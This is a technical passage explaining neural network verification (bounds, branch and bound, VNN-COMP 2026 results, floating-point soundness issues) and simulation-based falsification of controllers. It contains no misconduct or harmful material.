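The lower limit is below −0.5, so the property might fail. But y can only be −1.2 if h1 and h2 both equal 1. That pair is a spurious counterexample because h1 reaches 1 only at the input (1, 0), and h2 only at (1, 1). The interval calculation includes it because it tracks each neuron's range separately and ignores that raising x2 lowers one sum and raises the other.

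The intervals are still a sound abstraction, in the sense used in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019), so they can prove a property even though they raise false alarms. A lower limit of −0.4 would have proved this property.

Better bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. CROWN, a widely used method, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For a sum z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

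h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x1 + x2)/2 = x1 + 0.5

and therefore y ≥ 0.3 − x1 ≥ −0.7. The x2 terms cancel, and the lower limit rises from −1.2 to −0.7. This is still too low to prove the property. One of the inputs at which the new bound reaches −0.7 is (1, 0), but running the network there gives y = −0.2. The bound allowed h2 to be as large as 0.5 at that point, while its real value is 0.

The attack found an input with y = −0.2, so the minimum of y is at most −0.2, and the bound shows that it is at least −0.7. The property is undecided because −0.5 lies between these two values.

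### Branch and bound

Branch and bound closes the gap by dividing the problem into parts and bounding each part. A natural way to divide it is by whether a neuron is on or off.

If h1 is off, it contributes 0. Since h2 is at most 1, y is at least 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which settles that half without any need to consider the state of h2. If h1 is on, it equals x1 − x2 exactly, but the straight-line bound on h2 still gives only −0.7. This half has to be split again:

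| Part | y in this part | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| h1 off | 0.8 − h2 | −0.2 |
| h1 on, h2 off | 0.8 − x1 + x2 | −0.2 |
| h1 on, h2 on | 1.8 − 2x1 | −0.2 |

y stays above −0.5 in every part, so the property holds. The proof needed only three parts because one bound covered two of the four patterns. The attack had already found an input with y = −0.2, which is the true minimum.

Splitting the inputs also works. If we cut the square into four strips, each spanning 0.25 in x2, plain interval arithmetic gives y ≥ −0.45 in every strip, which is enough. This method suits networks with few inputs, but tools more often split on neurons for image classifiers with thousands of inputs.

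A verifier typically combines these methods as follows.

1. It attacks the whole region, and returns any input that violates the property.
2. If the attack fails, it computes bounds for the region. If they satisfy the property, it reports a proof.
3. Otherwise it splits the region and bounds each part, discarding the parts whose bounds satisfy the property and splitting the others again.
4. It stops when no parts are left, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. In the last case the answer is "unknown".

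The tool can find a candidate counterexample in the first step or during the splitting. Whenever the bound for a part is too low, it can run the real network on the input where the bound is lowest. The input (1, 0) was such a candidate for the weaker property, which it turned out to satisfy, but it violates the original property that y never falls below 0. Once every neuron in a part has a fixed state, a linear program finds the exact minimum and an input that attains it, apart from rounding.

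The steps vary between tools. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, first tries a fixed number of samples, then computes a rough bound, then a tighter one, and finally attempts an exact analysis (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A verifier can also pass the bounds to a solver that represents each neuron's on/off state as a variable equal to 0 or 1. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), this makes the method complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always reaches an answer if given enough time.

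Verification time depends heavily on how many neurons have undetermined states. If the bounds show that a neuron is always on or always off in the region, the verifier doesn't need to split on it. Relusplitter, a tool by Li and Nguyen at George Mason University, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undetermined neurons. This makes a property harder to verify without changing whether it holds.

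### What the tools could solve in 2026

Researchers measure progress in the field at an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, which had thirteen tools and 3,373 instances in the regular track. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The property specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A tool can report that the property holds or is violated. If it reports a violation, it must supply an input that violates the property, which the organisers then run.

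| Tool | Place | Counterexamples | Proofs | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved about 94 per cent of the instances. Vibecheck, which came second, uses a similar mixture of methods, and its makers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

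SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs PGD, computes bounds and then stops, without splitting. Running without a graphics processor, it found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. This suggests that more complex methods matter much more for proving safety than for finding failures.

The total counterexample counts somewhat overstate how well SuperSimple compares with α,β-CROWN, because each found 662 on safeNLP, a single benchmark of small text classifiers. On all the other benchmarks together, α,β-CROWN found 520 and SuperSimple found 345.

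The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but verifiers check much narrower properties of the large ones. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on selected benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What has to hold | Instances | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | A controller's safety certificate is valid for every state in a bounded space | 12 | 6 | 6 |
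| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice to aircraft obeys given rules over ranges of flight conditions | 186 | 47 | 139 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label stays the same for small changes to one image | 200 | 33 | 127 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | The label stays the same for small changes to chosen pixels of one image | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. When researchers first verified them, individual properties took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

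The 18 instances for VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values slightly. α,β-CROWN proved every one, which is impressive for a network of this size, but each proof covers only images close to one photograph. Together, the proofs do not show that VGG-16 classifies any other photograph correctly. Proving that a network is safe on every input it could receive in use is a much larger task, and Cersyve attempts something close to it only for very small networks.

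The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Some networks in another benchmark, TLLVerifyBench, have tens of millions of parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 of the benchmark's instances. Far smaller image classifiers can be harder to verify. Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of six classifiers that had been trained to make robustness easier to prove. With 1,000 seconds per property, the tool gave no answer for 2,994, including 14 per cent of the properties tested on one network.

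### Testing the verifiers with known answers

An outsider can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report of "proved" usually comes with nothing to check. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the report may be right or the attacks may have failed. Benchmarks with known answers help to distinguish these cases.

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester designed SAT ReLU. Each instance starts as a random logical formula over yes/no variables, and it is already known whether any assignment makes the formula true. Manino translates the formula into a network with one hidden layer. Half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half checks that every input is exactly 0 or 1. The property is violated exactly when the formula has a solution, so the correct answer to each instance is known in advance. Half of the 100 formulas have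 a solution.

In 2026, four tools solved all 100 instances. NNV and its successor n2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the other instances. The construction also shows why we can't expect any verifier to be fast in every case. Such a verifier would also solve these logic problems quickly, and no known method does.

Zhou and colleagues use hidden counterexamples to test whether verifiers produce false proofs. Every region with a hidden counterexample is unsafe, so any proof that it is safe is false. The verifier's preliminary attack will usually miss the counterexample, which leaves the decision to the bounds. Three of the four verifiers tested produced false proofs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with an average-pooling layer, which replaces small windows of an image with their averages, both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT wrongly certified every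 unsafe instance as safe.

The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use to compute bounds. The code returned wrong bounds without warning whenever the size of the pooling window differed from the distance from one window to the next. The developers fixed it after receiving the test cases. Comparing α,β-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have revealed the bug on this network, because both gave the same answer. Marabou's false proofs concerned small image transformers and a network with a different neuron function, and their exact cause is still unknown.

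VNN-COMP 2026 included a new SoundnessBench of 60 instances on two networks, some with hidden counterexamples and some without. SuperSimple's attack found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39, so splitting a region can also help find failures that a plain attack misses. However, the α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark and may have been better prepared for it than the other teams.

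Without known answers, an unusual result is difficult to judge. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances in the competition's benchmark of small vision transformers, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. ACT may have a better method, or some of its proofs may be unsound. Zhou and colleagues recall that Marabou also reported proofs for the whole benchmark in 2023, and that these later turned out to be unsound. The benchmark's designers removed the images for which a strong PGD attack found an adversarial example, so the absence of counterexamples in 2026 does little to rule out unsound proofs. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

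### Why these tools do not reach large language models

The vision transformers in that benchmark have about 70,000 parameters and two or three layers. The designers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalisation with a simpler component. In each of the 200 instances, no pixel value can change by more than 1/255 of its range. Even so, α,β-CROWN could not decide 77 of them.

Attention layers are part of the difficulty. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes an attention layer as mainly two matrix multiplications and a softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If there are two scores, each between 0 and 1, either weight can be as high as 0.73. Plain intervals allow both weights to be 0.73 at once, although they would then add up to 1.46. This is the same mistake as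 h1 = h2 = 1, and it can grow from layer to layer.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) derives the tightest bound possible from the ranges of the scores alone and tests it on attention models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. There is also no exact solver for standard transformers, so for each claim about a transformer, *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026), which certifies the effects of edits to a network, reports both the largest region that bound propagation can certify and the smallest region in which PGD finds a violation. The true limit lies between these two regions.

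Tighter softmax bounds would not be enough to verify a chatbot. A prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and they do not form a small box around one example. The model also generates its reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a property of a whole reply involves hundreds of linked runs of the model. Nobody has a formula over the model's outputs that holds exactly when a reply is harmful.

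Researchers have verified smaller text models. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes bound-based tools for recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences, and one for transformers called DeepT. But *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) noted that most work in the field had been on images, and most of the benchmarks in 2026 also use images. The main text benchmark is safeNLP.

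The two safeNLP classifiers perform tasks that a chatbot's safety filter might need. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries. The designers took a sentence, produced variants with the same meaning by changing letters, words or the whole phrasing, and used the language model Sentence-BERT to convert each variant into a list of numbers. They drew the smallest box containing all these lists. The property requires the classifier to give every point in the box the correct label. Each classifier has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,000 parameters.

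α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 instances, finding 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The verified component is only the small classifier, and Sentence-BERT, which is far larger, lies outside the proof. A proof does cover every variant that the designers generated, but they could have checked those by running them one at a time. It is more valuable for other rewordings whose numbers happen to fall inside the box, and it does not cover any that fall outside.

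Each of the 662 counterexamples is a list of 30 numbers that the classifier gets wrong. Anyone can run the list through the classifier, and it is a witness against the classifier's stated property. But there may be no sentence that Sentence-BERT would convert into those numbers. To show that the whole filter fails, someone would have to find such a sentence and run it through both networks.

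## Why a network counterexample can fail when it is run

Two computers can give slightly different outputs for the same network and input. If a violation is small enough, the counterexample can therefore pass its finder's check but fail a colleague's, even though both ran it correctly.

### Three versions of one network

The bounds and constraints for the two-neuron network describe a network over the real numbers, where every sum is exact. A search tool approximates that network, usually in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The deployed network has the same weights but its own number format, software library and hardware. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that exchange formats such as ONNX, in which verification benchmarks usually store their networks, do not specify these details.

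Computers store most non-integers as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits: 24 in the 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit one. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number it can store. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, neighbouring 32-bit numbers lie 2 apart, so 16,777,217 rounds back to 16,777,216. In 32-bit arithmetic this gives

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

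(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

although both sums should equal 1. With 64 bits the first sum also gives 1, and the same problem appears only at 2⁵³. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use sums like these to show that the result depends on both the order and the precision of the operations.

The order of addition matters because a neuron may add up thousands of products, and the library adds them in an order that suits the processor. A graphics processor does many of these additions in parallel. The order can change with the hardware, the library, or the batch size (the number of inputs the network processes together), and on some systems it varies from run to run.

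The two-neuron network shows how a violation can disappear. The property is that y = 0.8 − h1 − h2 never falls below 0, and the input is (0.9, 0.1 − 10⁻⁹).

| Step | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.9 | 0.899999976 |
| x2 | 0.099999999 | 0.100000001 |
| h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.800000001 | 0.799999952 |
| x1 + x2 | 0.999999999 | 1 |
| h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| The constant 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.800000012 |
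| y | −0.000000001 | +0.00000006 |

In exact arithmetic y is −10⁻⁹, which violates the property, but in 32-bit arithmetic y is about +6 × 10⁻⁸, which satisfies it. A tool using 64-bit arithmetic would compute −10⁻⁹ accurately to many digits and report a counterexample that would fail on a 32-bit deployment.

Most of the discrepancy arises before the network does any arithmetic. The 32-bit format cannot store 0.9 or 0.099999999 exactly, so the deployed network receives a slightly different input. Even with exact arithmetic, that stored input would already give y = +2.5 × 10⁻⁸. Rounding the constant and the subtraction raises y slightly further.

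Rounding can also create a violation. SoftSign, a function some networks use in place of ReLU, divides x by |x| + 1. Over the real numbers, it never decreases as x increases, but Manino and colleagues give two 32-bit inputs for which it does. At 15, the result is exactly 0.9375, and at 15.00000286 it is 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input produces a number halfway between two storable ones, which the computer rounds up, making the divisor slightly too large. These inputs are a valid witness against a 32-bit program, but a proof about the real-valued function would not reveal the violation.

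### How the verification competition checks counterexamples

In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers, Kaulen and colleagues, encountered counterexamples that violated the property on the hardware where a tool had found them but not on the machine used for checking. They published two sets of results, one requiring an exact violation and one allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

The tolerance made many more proofs count as wrong. SobolBox's incorrect results rose from 55 to 437, CORA's from 2 to 20, NNV's from 0 to 19, NeuralSAT's from 5 to 17 and PyRAT's from 0 to 2. Each tool's accepted proofs fell by as many as its incorrect results rose, and NNV dropped from fifth place to sixth. The number of counterexamples credited to each tool stayed the same. This suggests that near-violations found by some tools were now accepted as refutations of other tools' proofs. Some of the refuted proofs may have been wrong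 anyway, because SobolBox bases its claims of safety on sampling and can miss real violations.

A tolerance changes the property being checked. In the two-neuron network, the minimum of y over the square is −0.2, so it is true that y never falls below −0.2 there. But if the checker accepts inputs up to 10⁻⁴ outside the square, (1.00005, 0.5) counts as allowed and gives y = −0.2001. A tool that returns this input has correctly refuted a slightly different property, which doesn't contradict another tool's proof of the original. According to Ladner and colleagues, both answers could in principle have counted as correct under the earlier rules.

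For 2026 the organisers treated inputs and outputs differently:

1. The input must satisfy the original specification with no tolerance, so (1.00005, 0.5) fails.
2. The organisers ignore any output in the tool's file and run the input through ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU, with fixed versions of the supporting software.
3. If the new output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and can refute another tool's proof.
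4. If the output comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the counterexample goes into a separate class, "correct with tolerance". It earns full points but cannot refute a proof.

The input (1, 0.5) would fall into the last class because it lies inside the square and, in 32-bit arithmetic, gives a y of about −0.19999999, just short of a violation. Two tools with contradictory answers can therefore still both score points, but the near-violation no longer counts as evidence against the proof.

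Using the same software for every check makes the verdict repeatable, but ONNX Runtime also rounds its results, so the check doesn't establish what the network would do in exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues accept that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary may change class depending on how the network is run. The hardware can also vary, because each team chose from several machine types and the check ran on the CPU of the chosen machine.

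A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect answer lost 150, and "unknown" scored zero, so giving a doubtful answer raises the expected score only if it has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must support it with a counterexample. If that counterexample passes the check, the tool that reported a proof is wrong.

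The 2026 regular track results include a count headed "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The other five tools had none.

These mistake counts can include false proofs, counterexamples that failed the check, and missing files. Agate's developer, David Shriver, reported that a last-minute bug in the code that prepared counterexamples for output made them invalid. Agate received credit for 254 proofs but no counterexamples. Much of its mistake count may therefore come from faulty files rather than faulty reasoning.

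### Inputs that refute a proof

Rounding can also make a proof fail for the deployed network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched systematically for such failures in MIPVerify, a verifier that turns the robustness question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver. MIPVerify is complete in theory, but the solver works in 64-bit arithmetic and does not model how the deployed network rounds.

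The search starts from a test image that MIPVerify reports as robust. It darkens the image until a further brightness change of less than 10⁻⁷ would make MIPVerify report a violation. It then uses MIPVerify to find the permitted variant of this image that comes closest to getting a different label. Finally, it makes random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of that variant, runs the deployed implementation after each change, and keeps any change that reduces the correct label's lead.

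Jia and Rinard tried 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five implementations of the same calculation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Two ran on a CPU and three on a graphics processor. The search refuted MIPVerify's claim in 82 of the 320 cases, including at least eight for each implementation. The Winograd method, which is faster but produces larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. In 18 cases the implementation misclassified the variant before the random changes began.

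Each success is a pair of images that anyone with the same implementation can test. Jia and Rinard also made sure that the distance between the images stayed within the limit in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, so rounding of the limit itself cannot explain the result. The images are unusual, however, because the search adjusts their brightness until they are at the edge of what the verifier can prove. The experiment therefore shows that a proof can be false, but does not estimate how often proofs about ordinary photographs are false.

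Jia and Rinard argue that proving slightly more than one claims does not guarantee robustness, because the size of the rounding error depends on the network. An example of this precaution is to verify changes of up to 0.1 but promise robustness only up to 0.09999. Verifiers with loose bounds already leave some margin for rounding error. CROWN, whose bounds are less exact than MIPVerify's, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so it made no false claims about the darkened images. When Jia and Rinard designed the network as well as the input, however, CROWN produced a false proof, which they refuted on all five implementations.

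Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the same idea on a method that deliberately overestimates how sensitive a network is. The method certifies an image if the correct label's lead exceeds a Lipschitz constant times the permitted distance. The certifier was formally proved correct and computed in exact fractions, so it made no rounding errors of its own. Murray still found false certificates for all three 32-bit networks tested, but only for permitted distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The distances were larger with 16-bit arithmetic, between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, and smaller with 64-bit arithmetic, around 10⁻¹⁵.

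At the distances normally used to evaluate these networks, such as 0.3 for MNIST, the search found no false certificates for ordinary test images. But when Murray altered the weights to enlarge the rounding errors, the search refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates for MNIST, 204 for Fashion-MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10. The change lowered the MNIST network's accuracy only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The practical risk at ordinary distances therefore seems small for naturally trained networks, but someone who receives a network from an untrusted source cannot assume this.

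Murray's certifier subtracts a bound on the rounding error before accepting an image. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted, and the extra requirement had little downside except on CIFAR-10.

### Networks that change with their environment

Szász and colleagues took the case of a hostile designer further. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where a proof holds for the network over the real numbers, from practical soundness, where it holds for every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. For example, interval arithmetic can round every bound outwards and still miss a deployed output if the deployed network adds the same numbers in a different order. If that order is known and fixed, the verifier can make its bounds sound by using the same order. If the order can vary, the verifier must account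 for every possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is in general computationally intractable.

One experiment used five modified versions of an MNIST classifier that behave normally in some computing environments and give wrong labels in others. Two versions respond to the precision of the arithmetic, and three respond to the order in which numbers are added. The environment triggers the wrong labels without any special input.

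The 32-bit and 64-bit versions worked as intended, with 98.11 per cent accuracy in one precision and 0.11 per cent in the other. The order-sensitive versions ran in eight environments, covering every combination of two libraries, two processor types (CPU or graphics processor) and two batch sizes (one or ten images). The table shows the accuracy of the easiest version to trigger.

| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
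|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Changing only the batch size reversed the behaviour in three of the four rows. A witness recorded on a graphics processor with one image at a time would not reproduce if a colleague tested ten images together. The second order-sensitive version misbehaved in only one of the eight environments, and the third in none.

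Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 MNIST test images. None gave false proofs for the easiest order-sensitive version, but six did for the second. All ten did for the third and for the precision-sensitive version used in the test.

Some of these failures are more worrying than others. No tested environment triggered the third version, so missing it matters only if some other environment does. A user who knows that the deployed network runs in 32-bit arithmetic could choose a verifier that models it. The results for the second version are harder to dismiss, because six configurations certified a network that fails in an ordinary combination of library, processor and batch size. Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier, and expect that such a verifier would have to make strong assumptions about the environment.

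Another approach is to verify the deployed code itself with tools that model 32-bit arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11 per cent of the programs and incorrect ones for 3 per cent. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

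### What to record, and how large a margin to seek

For a network, the environment entry in a witness file should give the number format, the library and its version, the processor model and the batch size. It should also name the algorithm used for each kind of layer, if the library offers a choice, because Jia and Rinard's five implementations all came from the same library.

The file should store the input as exact bits or with enough decimal digits to recover them, which takes nine significant digits for a 32-bit number and 17 for a 64-bit one. With six digits, both SoftSign inputs would be stored as 15.0000 and the violation would be lost. The input must also lie inside X after rounding. If a pixel's upper limit is 0.1, an attack that clips the pixel to 0.1 in 32-bit arithmetic stores about 0.1000000015, and a check with no tolerance would reject it. Keeping the input slightly inside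 its limits prevents this.

The file should also record the output and its margin, the amount by which the output violates the property. In the two-neuron network, the input (0.9, 0.05) has a margin of 0.05, while (0.9, 0.1 − 10⁻⁹) has a margin of 10⁻⁹.

An error bound shows how much margin is enough. In the standard model that Murray uses, each rounding changes a number by at most a fraction u of its size, apart from a negligible extra error for extremely small numbers. For 32-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The two-neuron network stores three rounded numbers (x1, x2 and 0.8) and performs five additions or subtractions, and none of the values exceeds 2. Each of these eight roundings therefore changes y by at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and together they change it by less than 10⁻⁶, whatever the order of the sums. A margin of 0.05 is 50,000 times that bound. It would also be enough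 in 16-bit arithmetic, where u is 2⁻¹¹ and the same calculation gives a total error below 0.008.

A witness needs a larger margin in a larger network because rounding errors accumulate. When a neuron adds n products, the error can be as large as about n × u times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition, where u is the unit roundoff (about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision). For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 50, this is 0.003 for one neuron, and later layers can amplify it. The actual error is usually far below this worst-case bound, so running the witness in several precisions, libraries and batch sizes shows more realistically how much the output varies. The bound is still needed if the network may have been built to behave differently in settings that these runs don't cover.

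Finding a counterexample with a larger margin often takes little extra search. PGD can continue after the score first drops below zero and keep the input with the lowest score, and a solver can minimise y instead of accepting any y below zero. In the two-neuron network, this would replace a marginal violation with an input such as (1, 0), where y is −0.2. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research on counterexamples that hold across different hardware. For an ordinary network, a large margin is the most direct way to obtain such a counterexample.

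Sometimes the only counterexamples violate the property by a tiny margin. They may still matter, because a classifier changes its label even when the new label leads by very little. In that case, the report should specify which version of the network fails. For example, at the input (0.9, 0.1 − 10⁻⁹), the two-neuron network violates its property over the real numbers and in 64-bit arithmetic, but the 32-bit version satisfies it at the nearest input it can store.

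## Searching for failures of controllers and game players in simulation

A braking controller reads its sensors many times a second, and each command it gives changes what the sensors read next. A long series of outputs that each look reasonable may lead to a crash, and one bad output may do no harm, so searches for controller failures run the whole system in a simulator. The input is a scenario, such as a road and a set of starting speeds, or a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor errors. The witness is the whole trajectory from the start to the failure.

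### Robustness as a search score

A checker that returns only pass or fail cannot guide a search, because nearly every run passes. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) gives this as the reason true-or-false verdicts do not suit optimisation. Engineers instead write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, and compute a robustness value from the run's trace. The value is negative if the run violates the requirement and positive if it satisfies it, and its size shows by how much.

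In signal temporal logic (STL), a few rules are enough for most requirements:

- "x is greater than c" has the value x − c at each moment.
- "Not A" has the value of A with its sign reversed.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" takes the larger.
- "Always A" takes the smallest value of A over the period, and "eventually A" takes the largest.

Suppose a car must always stay more than 2 metres behind the car in front, and a run gives distances of 9, 6, 3.1 and 1.7 metres. Subtracting 2 gives margins of 7, 4, 1.1 and −0.3. The smallest margin is −0.3, so the run violates the requirement by 0.3 metres. If the simulator had recorded only the first three distances, the smallest margin would have been 1.1 and the run would have passed.

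An optimiser lowers this value by running the simulator again and again. In an invented case, it may choose how hard the car in front brakes, up to 8 metres per second squared:

| Simulation | Braking of the car in front | Smallest distance | Robustness | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 m/s² | 5.2 m | 3.2 | Try softer braking |
| 2 | 2 m/s² | 6.0 m | 4.0 | Discard, try harder braking |
| 3 | 5 m/s² | 3.4 m | 1.4 | Keep, go further |
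| 4 | 7 m/s² | 1.7 m | −0.3 | Stop and save the run |

Real searches have more values to choose. In one benchmark with a line of five cars, the search chooses 40 numbers, which set the first car's throttle and brake in each of 20 five-second segments. The gradient methods that work on neural networks can rarely be used. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that the nested minima and maxima and the simulator's complexity generally make robustness a jagged function with many local minima. Most tools therefore use methods that need no derivatives, such as evolutionary search or Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the runs so far and uses it to choose the next one.

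Robustness can also mislead the search when a requirement mixes quantities on different scales. One gearbox requirement is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. "If A then B" means "not A or B", so its robustness is the larger of −A and B, where A and B stand for the robustness of each condition. Suppose the engine peaks at 4,000 and the early speed peaks at 30. Then A is −1,000 and B is 5, so the robustness is 1,000. Raising the speed to 34 brings the run closer to breaking the speed limit, but the robustness is still 1,000. The search gets no information about speed until the engine peak is close to or below 3,000.

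### Any failure, a likely failure or an avoidable one

S-TaLiRo and Breach are the standard tools for falsification, the search for an input that violates a temporal-logic requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes both as open-source MATLAB toolboxes. The user supplies a model, a requirement and the permitted inputs, and the tool searches for starting conditions and an input signal that give negative robustness. The basic method treats common and absurd scenarios alike. The gearbox benchmark, for example, lets the driver press the throttle and the brake fully at the same time. If nobody drives like that, the user has to exclude it from the permitted inputs before the search begins, or the tool may return a false positive.

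Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee and Mengshoel (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system, looking for near mid-air collisions. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

where the s are states of the simulation, the a are disturbances, and E is the set of failure states. At each time step a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from a reward, picks a disturbance. The simulator returns the probability of that step and whether a failure has occurred, and both enter the reward. The result is a sequence of disturbances that ends in failure, along with its likelihood.

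Suppose a controller fails once four sensor errors add up to 4 metres, and each error independently follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. One error of 4 metres followed by three of zero would cause a failure, and so would four errors of 1 metre. The second sequence is about 400 (e⁶) times as likely. A falsification tool could return either, while adaptive stress testing favours the second. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that adaptive stress testing found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline methods. But ranking failures by likelihood depends on the simulator's probabilities. If real sensor errors tend to persist from one moment to the next, treating them as independent gives the wrong likelihoods.

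Even a likely failure may be one no controller could prevent, such as hitting a pedestrian who steps out a metre in front of a moving car. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the original method tends to find unavoidable failures and to find the same type repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the search, which then found a wider range of failures. Lee and Mengshoel's differential version offers another check, because it looks for scenarios in which one system fails and another does not, which shows that the failure was avoidable.

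*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests whether learned policies avoid failures that are avoidable. The method first explores the environment without the policy, backtracking from dead ends, until it finds a sequence of actions that completes the task. It then marks boundary states along this reference run, where a wrong action leads inevitably to an unsafe state. Each test replays the actions up to a boundary state or a point near it, lets the policy take over, and outputs a short action sequence with a verdict on whether the policy stayed safe.

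In a deterministic environment, the reference run proves that each of these states had a safe way out. The policy might never enter them on its own, however, so a failure may be real but irrelevant to normal use. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) adds that a suitable reference run can be hard to find and may not pass near every danger. According to *Gimitest* (2026), other methods use genetic algorithms and learned models to search for starting states and configurations from which the policy fails.

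### Results and validation at ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) reports how eight tools tried to violate requirements on simulated systems such as a gearbox, a pacemaker and a steam condenser with a neural-network controller. The rules called for ten trials per requirement and allowed up to 1,500 simulations. The table gives the number of trials that found a violation, with the average number of simulations those trials needed in brackets. These results all use piecewise constant inputs.

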